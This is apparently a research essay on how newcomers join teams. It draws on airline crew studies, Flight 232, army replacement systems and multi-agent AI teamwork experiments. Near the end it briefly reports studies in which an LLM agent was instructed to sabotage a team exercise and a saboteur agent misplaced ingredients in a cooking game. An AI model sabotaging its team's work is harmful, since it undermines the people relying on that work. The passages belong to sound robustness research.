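Two copies of the *NestRL* agent might work together less well, because both have learned to choose first. Two LLM agents with the same rule for interrupting themselves could abandon their tasks at the same moment and swap jobs. Designers of all-AI teams may need to give one agent priority or add some randomness.

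### Applying the transfer test

Learning teammates' habits helps people anticipate behavior that roles and briefings don't specify. An AI agent can do the same if it can observe its teammates, has a reasonable idea of how they might behave, and changes its plans when it learns something new. Of these, LLM agents are weakest at changing their plans.

LLM agents have been shown to do better when they track a partner's behaviour and use it to decide when to make a new plan, though only with simulated partners in a cooking game. Training with adaptive partners has also been shown to help conventional agents work with simulated partners, and it probably helps them work with people. The human study is weaker evidence for partner modelling itself, because PACE also models its partners.

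It is *plausible but untested* that partner models would help LLM agents in work such as programming. Researchers could test this with the submarine design. Pairs of coding agents would work together for several days and keep notes on each other. Each agent would then do one job with its usual partner and one with an equally capable partner from another pair. Before these jobs, the researchers would remove some agents' notes. If the notes helped only with the usual partner, the agents would have learned about that partner and not just about the work.

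Such notes could also become misleading, because an update can suddenly change an AI teammate's habits. An agent should record which version of a teammate it observed and treat the notes as starting probabilities that a few surprising actions can overturn.

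## Who leads a new team, and whose knowledge gets used?

A newcomer that has learned its teammates' habits may notice one of them making a mistake. This helps only if the newcomer speaks up and the others listen, and differences in rank can make both harder. An airline captain has the final say, but captains and first officers normally take turns flying, so the junior pilot is responsible for checking the senior one on about half of all flights.

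### The captain at the controls

If it made no difference who was flying, captains should have been flying in about half of the 37 accidents that the NTSB reviewed. They were flying in 30. Part of the excess has an innocent explanation, because captains usually steer the aircraft on the ground, may keep flights in bad weather for themselves, and sometimes take over when things go wrong. The NTSB set aside the 22 accidents in which any of this might have mattered. Captains were flying in 13 of the other 15. If each pilot were equally likely to be flying, the chance of 13 or more would be

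P = (105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.004

where 105, 15 and 1 are the numbers of ways to choose 13, 14 and 15 accidents out of 15. That is about 1 in 270, but the NTSB drew no conclusion from so few accidents.

*Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents* (Becker and Ayton, 2024) found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 841 accidents and incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2020. Captains were flying in 71% of them, and in 80% of those that wrecked the aircraft. To check whether captains simply fly more often, Becker and Ayton looked at 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife, which shouldn't depend on who is flying. Captains were flying in 14 of these, which suggests that they don't fly more often, but such a small sample is compatible with captains flying anywhere from about 28% to 66% of the time. Unlike the NTSB, Becker and Ayton included accidents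 in bad weather, so captains may have been flying more of the difficult landings.

One likely reason why having the captain fly might be riskier is that flying takes attention away from decisions. In a simulator experiment that the NTSB cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying. Several researchers have therefore advised captains to hand over the controls in a crisis, but captains seem to do the opposite. The pilots announced a change of control in 55 of Becker and Ayton's cases, and the captain took over in 52 of them.

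The other possible reason is that a junior pilot is less willing to intervene. Becker and Ayton describe a simulator study by Behrend and Dehais in which 62 airline pilots faced a tailwind strong enough that they should have abandoned the landing. Captains and first officers who were flying made similar decisions. Among those who were monitoring, significantly more captains than first officers abandoned the landing. First officers could apparently judge the situation about as well as captains, but were less likely to act on that judgement when someone else was flying.

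### Errors that nobody challenged

The NTSB identified 302 errors in the 37 accidents it studied. Seventy of them were failures to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake, and these occurred in 31 accidents. First officers were responsible for 54 of the 70. In 53 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

Some kinds of mistake went unchallenged much more often than others. The figures below are approximate because investigators linked each failure to only one mistake and sometimes lacked evidence.

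| Kind of mistake | Number made | Number unchallenged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure, such as skipping a checklist | 73 | 11 |
| Handling of the aircraft | 46 | 9 |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 |
| Situational awareness, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 |

If the captain forgets a switch, the first officer can point it out and nobody will argue. Questioning a decision is harder because the captain may take it as a challenge to their authority. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were also failures to act. There is often no exact moment when continuing a poor approach becomes a mistake, so a first officer can keep waiting for the captain to correct it.

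The NTSB couldn't tell how often first officers noticed a mistake but kept quiet, and how often they didn't notice it. This matters because encouraging people to speak up won't help if they haven't noticed anything wrong.

Rank probably has a stronger effect between strangers. *Personality Factors in Flight Operations* (Chidester, Kanki and colleagues, 1990) suggests that junior crew members are tentative with a new captain because they are waiting for signs of how the captain wants the cockpit to run. After three days together, a first officer has a good idea of how the captain reacts to a blunt remark, and the captain may have learned that the first officer's mild questions are usually serious warnings. They don't know these things about each other at a first meeting, which is one reason for a captain to invite objections in the briefing.

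### Learning to object and to listen

Crew resource management grew out of accidents in which crews had the information they needed but didn't use it. The deadliest was the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. According to Becker and Ayton, investigators found that one captain had suppressed his crew's concerns. Early courses tried to make junior pilots more assertive and captains less authoritarian.

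The training covers what the NTSB calls inquiry, advocacy and assertion. In one accident the NTSB investigated, the captain failed to relate the remaining fuel to the time and distance from the airport, and the first officer didn't voice his concern in time. A first officer with this training might begin by asking how long the fuel will last. If the captain's answer is vague, the first officer recommends landing now and explains why. If the captain still doesn't respond, the first officer keeps pressing until the captain decides.

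Crews practise in a simulator and may then watch themselves on video. The NTSB proposed telling the pilot who is flying to make a deliberate mistake in these sessions, because the other pilot might otherwise have nothing to challenge. It wanted captains to practise receiving challenges as well as giving them.

There is reasonable evidence that the training changes how crews behave. The National Academies report highly significant changes in attitudes and better behaviour on real flights, though statistical significance doesn't measure how large the changes were. According to FAA guidance cited by the NTSB, attitudes tend to slip back without refresher training.

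It is much harder to tell whether the training prevents accidents. The rate of fatal accidents fell from just under one per million flights in 1990 to less than half that after 2000, but equipment and procedures were changing too. Becker and Ayton nevertheless conclude that the training fails to prevent poor teamwork, partly because the share of events with the captain flying rose between 2000 and 2020. This is weak evidence, because the share can rise even when training reduces accidents. Suppose training cut accidents from 70 to 40 when captains were flying and from 30 to 10 when first officers were. The captains' share would rise from 70% to 80%, even though total accidents had halved. Their data do show that training hasn't removed the imbalance.

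Getting junior pilots to speak up may not be enough either. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit recordings from 172 accidents. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, someone had raised a safety concern in all but two of them, but colleagues' responses varied. This doesn't contradict the NTSB, because a crew can discuss one hazard and still let a different mistake pass. Accident recordings probably make listening look worse than it usually is, because they exclude flights that landed safely after the captain heeded a warning.

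*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) examined 412 incidents of varying severity. Listening to concerns helped teams regain an accurate picture of the situation, which made incidents less severe. Listening may also be easier when the problem is mild, so lower severity could partly explain the listening.

### Three kinds of captain

Chidester and colleagues ran the five-flight simulator experiment mentioned earlier, in which crews under domineering captains improved by the second day. They used questionnaires to identify three types of captain: those who were warm and driven, those who were domineering (competitive, impatient and verbally aggressive), and those who were unmotivated and inclined to complain. They left out captains who fitted none of these types, so the differences between the groups are probably larger than those between typical captains. Each captain then flew with a randomly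 assigned first officer and flight engineer.

The 23 crews flew three times on the first day and twice on the second. The third and fifth flights were deliberately difficult. On the third, a control surface jammed and an oil warning came on. On the fifth, fog forced the crew to abandon the landing and then a hydraulic system failed. A retired airline captain sat in the cockpit and rated each crew out of five, without knowing which kind of captain it had.

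| Flight | Warm and driven | Domineering | Unmotivated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.85 | 3.40 | 3.23 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| 3 (difficult) | 3.95 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 4.37 | 3.79 | 3.12 |
| 5 (difficult) | 4.22 | 3.98 | 2.90 |

Crews under domineering captains were about a point behind the best crews on the first difficult flight, but only a quarter of a point behind on the second.

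The error counts don't show the same improvement. Crews under domineering captains averaged 18.3 errors a day, close to the 17.7 of crews under warm and driven captains, and the gap didn't change significantly between days. Crews under unmotivated captains averaged 23.2. Chidester and colleagues think the observer noticed poor coordination that hadn't yet caused mistakes. That is plausible, but only one observer rated the crews, and that person's standards may have shifted.

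If the improvement was real, Chidester and colleagues think the junior pilots had most likely learned to handle the captain. But the captains may have softened, or the last flight may have suited their style. Giving half of these crews a different domineering captain on the second day would help show which explanation is right. If their ratings fell back, the crews had probably learned to handle one particular person.

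A team that lasts only one day may have a difficult start and disband before its members get used to the leader. It therefore matters more who leads and whether the leader explains early how to raise a problem. Judging by the error counts, a domineering leader may do limited harm in a day, at least among professionals with clear procedures. An unmotivated leader seems to do more harm, and more time together didn't help.

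### Four agents, one expert

Groups of LLM agents with no leader have a different problem. The teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* did much worse than their expert, even when they knew who the expert was. In each team, four agents of equal status talked freely for four rounds, and the majority view then became the team's answer. The teams ranked 15 items in each of two survival exercises, Lost at Sea and a similar one set on the Moon, and one agent had notes based on the official solution from the US Coast Guard or NASA. In a third exercise, teams ranked four candidates for student president, and the information given to every agent pointed to the wrong answer.

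The error score was

E = Σ |r(i) − t(i)|

where r(i) is the team's rank for item i and t(i) is the correct rank. Lower is better, and a random ranking of 15 items would average about 75.

| Exercise | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert was | Team told | Team of four experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moon survival | 14.8 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 20.0 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
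| Student president | 2.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert hardly helped in the survival exercises. Teams with a named expert still had about 70% more error than the expert in the Moon exercise and 50% more in the sea exercise. Teams in which everyone had the notes did about as well as one expert, so discussion itself wasn't the problem.

The contrast with human groups is less certain because the researchers didn't test people on their version of the exercises, in which three agents without the notes could outvote the one that had them. In older studies, human groups performed as well as their expert when they knew who the expert was. The National Academies report that groups generally perform between the level of their average and best members, which is compatible with those studies because most groups don't know who is best.

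The researchers think the agents compromise when they should defer. In one conversation, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated suits. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. In the Moon and student president exercises, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that deferred more did better. The link was not significant in Lost at Sea. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages them to compromise, but they didn't compare models with and without such training.

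Stronger instructions can change the behaviour. On the Moon exercise, a prompt found by automated search cut the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two-thirds of the gap with the expert alone, whose error was 13.6. But it did so only by telling the other agents to copy the expert exactly, which makes the discussion pointless.

These exercises used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, small models from 2024. The researchers also tested teams that included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of exam-style questions. On four of the five, teams told which member was best placed to answer each question outscored their best single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team scored 36%, compared with 29% for its best member and 28% for a team without this information. The researchers used the correct answers to decide who was best placed, which no real team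 could do, so this is an optimistic test.

Compromise may at least protect a team from bad advice. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the survival exercises, the teams' results barely suffered. The other agents may have diluted its bad advice just as they diluted the expert's good advice. Averaging everyone's views wouldn't undo a harmful action, though. In the cooking game described earlier, the saboteur did serious damage by misplacing ingredients.

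### When should an AI newcomer lead, follow or object?

An agent that disagrees with a colleague needs to consider how reliable each of them is on this kind of question. Suppose the agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a and the colleague does so with probability h, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the agent is right is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

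If the agent is right 90% of the time and the colleague 80%, the agent will be right in about 69% of their disagreements. It should object, but because it will still be wrong nearly a third of the time, it should also check the facts if there is time. If the agent is right 70% of the time and the colleague 95%, the agent will be right in only 11% of disagreements. It should normally defer to the colleague, and mention its concern if a mistake would be serious.

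An agent has a good case for leading when the team needs a common plan quickly and the agent knows something the others don't. Leading can also mean making the first proposal, as o3 did in the mazes, while someone else makes the final decision.

The cockpit evidence suggests that the person with the final say should leave the detailed work to others. A person in charge who reviews an agent's code can easily object to it. If they write the code and the agent reviews it, the agent is in the first officer's position. It has no career to worry about, but its training may make it give way. Its instructions should therefore specify which problems it must raise and what it should do if nobody answers.

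People may respond badly to an agent in either position. In the video game experiment described earlier, teammates made less effort after an AI replaced a person. Reviewers who trust an agent might likewise stop checking its work. In the drone experiments, people volunteered less information to mixed crews, which suggests they might also dismiss an agent's warnings. An agent can reduce both risks by giving evidence a colleague can check quickly. For example, "The refund test fails for orders before 2022" is easier to evaluate than "I'm confident this is wrong".

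Researchers could test whether people follow an AI teammate too much or too little by having the AI raise both correct and incorrect objections during a shared task. They would tell half the participants that the objections come from a person, then count how often each group accepts each kind. If people accept fewer correct objections when they believe these come from an AI, they are ignoring it too much, and if they accept more incorrect ones, they are following it too readily.

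### Applying the transfer test

Having a leader lets a team settle disagreements quickly, and crew resource management is meant to keep lower-ranking members from staying silent when they notice a problem. An AI agent can lead or follow if its teammates know who makes the final decision and the agent can stick to a well-supported view.

Relying on teammates to defer to a known expert *does not carry over* to small LLM agents in the survival exercises. This approach has been *shown to help* stronger models answer exam questions, but only when they had unrealistically good information about who the expert was. A simple alternative, letting the expert make the final decision after the discussion, is *plausible but untested*. Some of the loss would probably remain, because in two of the exercises teams also did worse when the expert gave way to the others.

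Training agents to object is also *plausible but untested*. Researchers could test it by borrowing the NTSB's idea of a deliberate mistake. A lead agent would make a planted error in some tasks but not others, and the junior agent would get either general encouragement to speak up or specific instructions based on inquiry, advocacy and assertion. Researchers should count objections to sound decisions as well as to planted errors, because unfounded suspicion seemed to do harm in the cooking game. They should also record whether the lead agent changes course after an objection.

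## Is joining an established team harder than starting one together?

Someone who joins a team halfway through a job can't easily tell whether an odd arrangement is a mistake or was adopted for a good reason. People who start together know what they have agreed, but they have to agree on everything from scratch.

In one respect, joining an established team should be easier. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If everyone is a stranger, every pair is new. If one newcomer replaces a member, only the newcomer's n − 1 pairs are new, so the share of new pairs is

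(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/n

In a team of eight, that is a quarter. The team keeps most of its familiarity, although the newcomer has none.

A team's existing habits can also help a newcomer. The robot that copied a partner with a fixed habit could go wrong only at their first meeting in the aisle, while two robots that copied each other might never pass cleanly. Joining should therefore be easiest when the group's habits are consistent and visible, and hardest when they are unspoken or made sense only because of someone who has left.

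### The fourth pilot on Flight 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet. Debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the captain, first officer and flight engineer were on the third day of a trip and had flown together six times in 90 days. Denny Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor in first class, offered to help, and the captain, Al Haynes, immediately invited him to the cockpit. Fitch arrived about 13 minutes after the engine failed.

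Haynes (1991), in *The Crash of United Flight 232*, recalled that Fitch was little help at first. He was about 15 minutes behind the crew's thinking, and they had already tried everything he suggested. Once it was clear that he had no special knowledge of the problem, he asked what he could do, and Haynes gave him the throttles.

Nobody else was free to do this job properly. The pilots could steer only by varying the power of the two remaining engines, but both needed their hands for the control columns and had to let go to move a throttle. Haynes had been about to give the throttles to the flight engineer, who would then have had to stop talking to the airline by radio. Fitch stood between the pilots with one throttle in each hand. They told him when they wanted more or less bank, and after a few minutes the three were coordinating smoothly.

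In *CRM in the Cockpit*, Cookson (2025) analysed the transcript of the last 34 minutes to see how the crew absorbed Fitch. Soon after Fitch arrived, Haynes briefed him on the hydraulics, the elevators and the failed engine. They didn't introduce themselves until almost ten minutes after he came in. Fitch suggested having a beer when it was over. Haynes said he didn't drink but would have one, then went straight back to calling for small right turns. Haynes also put questions to everyone in the cockpit, such as how to lower the wheels, which let Fitch explain that they could fall into place under their own weight. Fitch took 17% of the recorded speaking turns, more than anyone except Haynes.

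The original crew could coordinate with less explanation. The first officer took over the radio from Haynes 14 times, usually by just answering when the controller called. Fitch seems to have mostly needed spoken instructions, though the transcript doesn't record gestures.

The airline's maintenance experts were also newcomers to the problem, and they had a harder time. Haynes recalled that the flight engineer had to tell them repeatedly that all three hydraulic systems had failed. Everything they proposed was either impossible or already done, and Haynes eventually told the engineer to stop talking to them. The calls were still useful because they alerted the airline's crisis centre, but explaining the situation took up much of the engineer's time. Fitch, by contrast, could see the instruments himself and do a job that needed only a short explanation.

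Fitch was also willing to question an order. Deseret News' *Pilots disagreed seconds before crash tape shows* reports that when Haynes called for less power in the last 20 seconds, Fitch objected that closing the throttles would leave them unable to steer. The aircraft hit the edge of the runway and broke up, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

### What one success can't prove

Haynes believed they reached the airport only because he let everyone contribute. Predmore (1991), in *Microcoding of communications in accident investigation*, notes that the captain of another damaged United aircraft, Flight 811, also credited crew resource management. These opinions deserve some weight, but nobody knows what would have happened on Flight 232 if the flight engineer had taken the throttles.

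Crews of DC-10 pilots and instructors later tried the same emergency in a simulator. They could control the aircraft's direction or its speed, for example, but not everything at once. This shows how difficult the task was, but not how much a fourth pilot helped. To measure that, researchers could give some crews a stranger to work the throttles and others a colleague they already knew.

Fitch was also unusually well prepared for a stranger. He worked for the same airline and had nearly 3,000 hours in DC-10s, compared with 665 for the first officer and 33 for the flight engineer. None of the crew had practised this emergency, so he had little established routine to learn. A newcomer to an ordinary flight might find it harder to fit in, because the crew would already have a way of doing everything. Selection bias is also a problem, because a passenger who got in the way probably wouldn't have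 become famous as Fitch did.

Some of what worked could fail elsewhere. Haynes often described the aircraft's behaviour to the controller in vague terms such as "a little bit". Cookson thinks this was appropriate for an emergency with no standard vocabulary, but notes that everyone involved was a native English speaker. McKinney, Barker and colleagues favoured more exact language in *The Role of Communication Values in Swift Starting Action Teams* (2004), such as saying an aircraft is ten knots slow instead of a little off its airspeed. In their study of 19 Air Force tanker crews, the crews that said early on how they wanted to communicate did better.

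### Replacing soldiers one at a time

Armies have much more experience adding newcomers to established groups. In the Second World War, the US Army replaced casualties individually. *Forging the Sword* (Towell, 2004) describes soldiers passing through a series of depots, sometimes for four or five months, before they joined a unit at the front. A postwar Army review found that their morale and efficiency fell steadily on the way. German recruits, by contrast, travelled to their division in organised groups and, where possible, joined it while it was resting behind the lines.

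For decades, many historians thought this helped explain why German units fought so well. In the late 1970s, Trevor Dupuy fitted a mathematical model to 81 engagements and concluded that German troops typically produced 20% more fighting power per man than the British and American troops they faced. John Sloan Brown objected that the model overstated the help Americans got from aircraft and artillery. He also thought it understated the advantage of defending, which the Germans had in 65 of the 78 battles he considered.

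Later historians argued that the German replacement system had largely broken down by mid-1944, while many American divisions took in individual replacements rapidly and still fought effectively. They cite, for example, the 88th Infantry Division, which had an excellent record in Italy. But the American commander there had improvised a way to rotate divisions out of the line, partly so they could absorb replacements. The 88th may therefore be better evidence for giving newcomers time to settle in than for sending them straight into battle.

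American replacements also travelled alone and waited in depots for months, and either could have harmed morale. Groups of friends might have lost heart in the depots too. On this evidence, replacing soldiers one at a time was hard on the newcomers, but well-led units could cope with it.

### The COHORT experiment

In 1981, the US Army began a large trial called COHORT, in which new soldiers trained together, joined a company together and were supposed to stay in it for three years. *Unit Manning System* (Vaitkus, 1994) compared the first ten COHORT companies sent to Europe with ordinary companies from the same battalions. The ordinary companies received replacements individually. Among junior soldiers, 55% in COHORT companies agreed that people in their company felt very close, compared with 25% in ordinary companies.

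This was the only consistent difference in the soldiers' attitudes. COHORT soldiers didn't reliably have more confidence in their leaders, training or weapons. Closeness also declined over a company's three years, though Towell reports that it never fell to the level of ordinary companies.

It is unclear whether COHORT companies performed better. Many of their commanders thought so, and those in one division said COHORT units overtook ordinary ones within 60 to 90 days. But the Army didn't score group exercises in a way that allowed a comparison, and a panel overseeing the programme advised researchers against trying to measure whether close-knit units would hold up better in battle.

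The trial also didn't stabilise membership as much as the Army intended. Officers continued to rotate, and soldiers could still move between units within a division. This makes the trial a weaker test of keeping people together, but it provides evidence about what happens when a leader joins a close-knit group. COHORT soldiers tended to share their complaints about a bad leader, so one unfair decision could turn a whole company against the leader who made it. They also objected to repeating exercises they had mastered, which embarrassed sergeants who had little else to teach them. Poor selection of sergeants made this worse, and in one division commanders removed about a third of the most senior sergeants in their companies and platoons.

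A close-knit group may therefore be harder to join than a loose one, especially for someone who has to lead it. The "instant units" in Israel partly avoided this problem because their components were all new to one another.

### When the old division of work no longer fits

Established groups usually benefit from their transactive memory of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a 1995 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which groups assembled electronics. Groups that had trained together remembered the procedure better, coordinated better and performed better than groups whose members had trained separately.

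The same knowledge can mislead a group after someone leaves. In *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007) studied groups that lost one member and gained another. The remaining members kept to their old division of knowledge even though it no longer fitted the people in the group, which hurt performance.

Suppose Ana knows the wiring of a radio, Ben knows the order of assembly and Cho knows how to test it. Dev, who is better at wiring than Ana, then replaces Cho. If Ana keeps the wiring and Dev takes over the testing, the group wastes Dev's skill and has nobody who can test the radio well. Three strangers would have had to ask each other who could do what, and might have divided the work better.

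The problem was reduced by asking the old members, before they started work, to reconsider what the group knew. This takes little time, and it puts the responsibility on the people best placed to act, because Ana and Ben can know what Dev can't, that the testing job was designed around Cho.

On Flight 232, the emergency had already forced the crew to rethink who did what. Fitch's job suited the situation because Haynes created it after Fitch arrived. If Fitch had taken over an existing seat instead, the crew would still have had nobody free to work the throttles.

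A change of members can sometimes help a group. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 small groups and found that those with a temporary guest or an absent member performed better on at least some of their work. A guest may prompt the others to explain habits they would otherwise never question. But only the guests were introduced as part of the experiment. The absences were unplanned, so groups with absent members may have differed in other ways.

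### AI teams whose members come and go

Researchers call the AI version of this problem open ad hoc teamwork, because agents may enter or leave during the task. An agent that has modelled its partners correctly can then end up with the wrong plan even though none of them has changed its habits. In the kitchen example, if the cook leaves and a second washer arrives, an agent that keeps washing dishes is following a plan that suited the previous team.

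Several newcomers may also arrive together. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots, some of which come from another company. It notes that earlier methods usually trained either the whole team or a single newcomer.

A small game from the paper shows why training a single newcomer may not be enough. Suppose that three agents see a job and the team succeeds only if exactly one of them takes it. The established agents each take it one time in three, independently. If one newcomer joins two of them and takes the job with probability p, the chance of success is

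p × (2/3)² + (1 − p) × 2 × (1/3) × (2/3) = 4/9

The answer is the same whatever p is, so a lone newcomer training with established teammates has no reason to prefer one habit over another. It could learn to take the job every time. The choice of habit matters once there are two newcomers and only one established agent.

| Newcomers | What they do | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Takes the job with any probability | 44% |
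| Two | Both always take it | 0% |
| Two | Each takes it one time in three, independently | 44% |
| Two | One always takes it and the other never does | 67% |

The two newcomers do best if they divide the work between themselves. They still fail a third of the time because they can't control the established agent, which sometimes takes the job as well.

Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, trains a varying number of newcomers alongside teammates that it doesn't control. Each newcomer learns a partner model that predicts what the other agents will see and do, and uses those predictions to choose its own actions. POAM also uses the established teammates' experience to learn to estimate how well a situation is likely to turn out, which helps early in training, when the newcomers are still incompetent.

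The researchers tested POAM in a predator-and-prey game and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. In every task, it either learned faster or reached a higher score than the alternatives, which included training an agent as the only newcomer and then using copies of it. Modelling teammates also helped POAM work with teams it had not trained with, although the same five training algorithms had produced both sets of teams.

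The number and type of teammates changed between episodes but not during one. The experiments therefore show that agents can cope with varied teams from the start, not that they can join one halfway through. The newcomers also all shared one network and couldn't communicate, so the results are weak evidence about LLM agents from different developers.

### What should a late arrival read?

The maze experiments with LLM agents come closer to testing a late arrival. When o3 joined two weak models partway through, it helped less the longer the two had already been talking. The weak models may have settled into a confusing way of describing the maze. They may also have made wrong moves and used up many of their turns, which would have left even a perfect newcomer less chance to help. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the earlier conversation but returning the team to the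 start with a full set of turns when o3 joins.

After a weak model replaced o3, the opening message o3 had written still helped, so one good message can remain useful after its writer is replaced, at least at the beginning of a task.

A longer project needs a proper handover. Suppose that on Wednesday morning another agent takes over the partial refunds for the online shop. The first agent might leave this note:

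> Refunds for new orders work and their tests pass. Refunds for orders from before 2022 don't work yet, because those amounts are in pounds, not pence (Priya confirmed this). I tried converting them in the database but stopped, because another agent is reorganising it. I'm converting them in the refund code instead. If the database work has finished, this is worth reconsidering. Tom hasn't approved Thursday's release, so could you ask him again?

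The note begins with the current state of the work, which the maintenance experts advising Flight 232 struggled to establish. It lists a failed attempt so that the newcomer won't suggest something already tried, as Fitch did. It also explains why an odd arrangement exists and when to reconsider it, which might prevent the mistake Lewis and colleagues observed.

An LLM agent could read the whole message history instead, but it would have to notice that Priya later corrected the first agent's assumption that every amount was in pence. Notes can also lose facts if each agent only summarises the previous agent's note. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers. The agents should therefore also keep the original messages and include their location in each note.

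### Applying the transfer test

An established team gives a newcomer working habits to adopt and colleagues who can explain them. This helps people when they can learn those habits and the group is willing to change the ones that no longer fit. LLM agents can read an explanation quickly, but they also need an accurate record and teammates that will revise the plan.

Training several newcomers to work both with each other and with established teammates has been *shown to help* conventional agents in games. The same training is *plausible but untested* for LLM agents that join human teams. Two other measures are also *plausible but untested*: handover notes, and asking a team to reconsider who does what whenever its members change.

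The military evidence is a weak reason to keep AI teams together. COHORT reliably made soldiers feel closer, but it wasn't shown to make their units perform better, and closeness may not matter in a team of AI agents. Unlike armies, designers can replace an agent with a copy that has the same model, instructions and notes, so the team may hardly need to adjust.

Researchers could test handovers on half-finished software projects by replacing one agent in a team of three and giving the newcomer either the code alone, the full message history or a short note. They would also give some of the projects to three new agents with the same note. If the all-new teams did better than the established teams with one newcomer, the old members' habits would be hurting the team more than their knowledge helped. Researchers could also ask half of the established teams to divide the work again and see whether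 that solves the problem.
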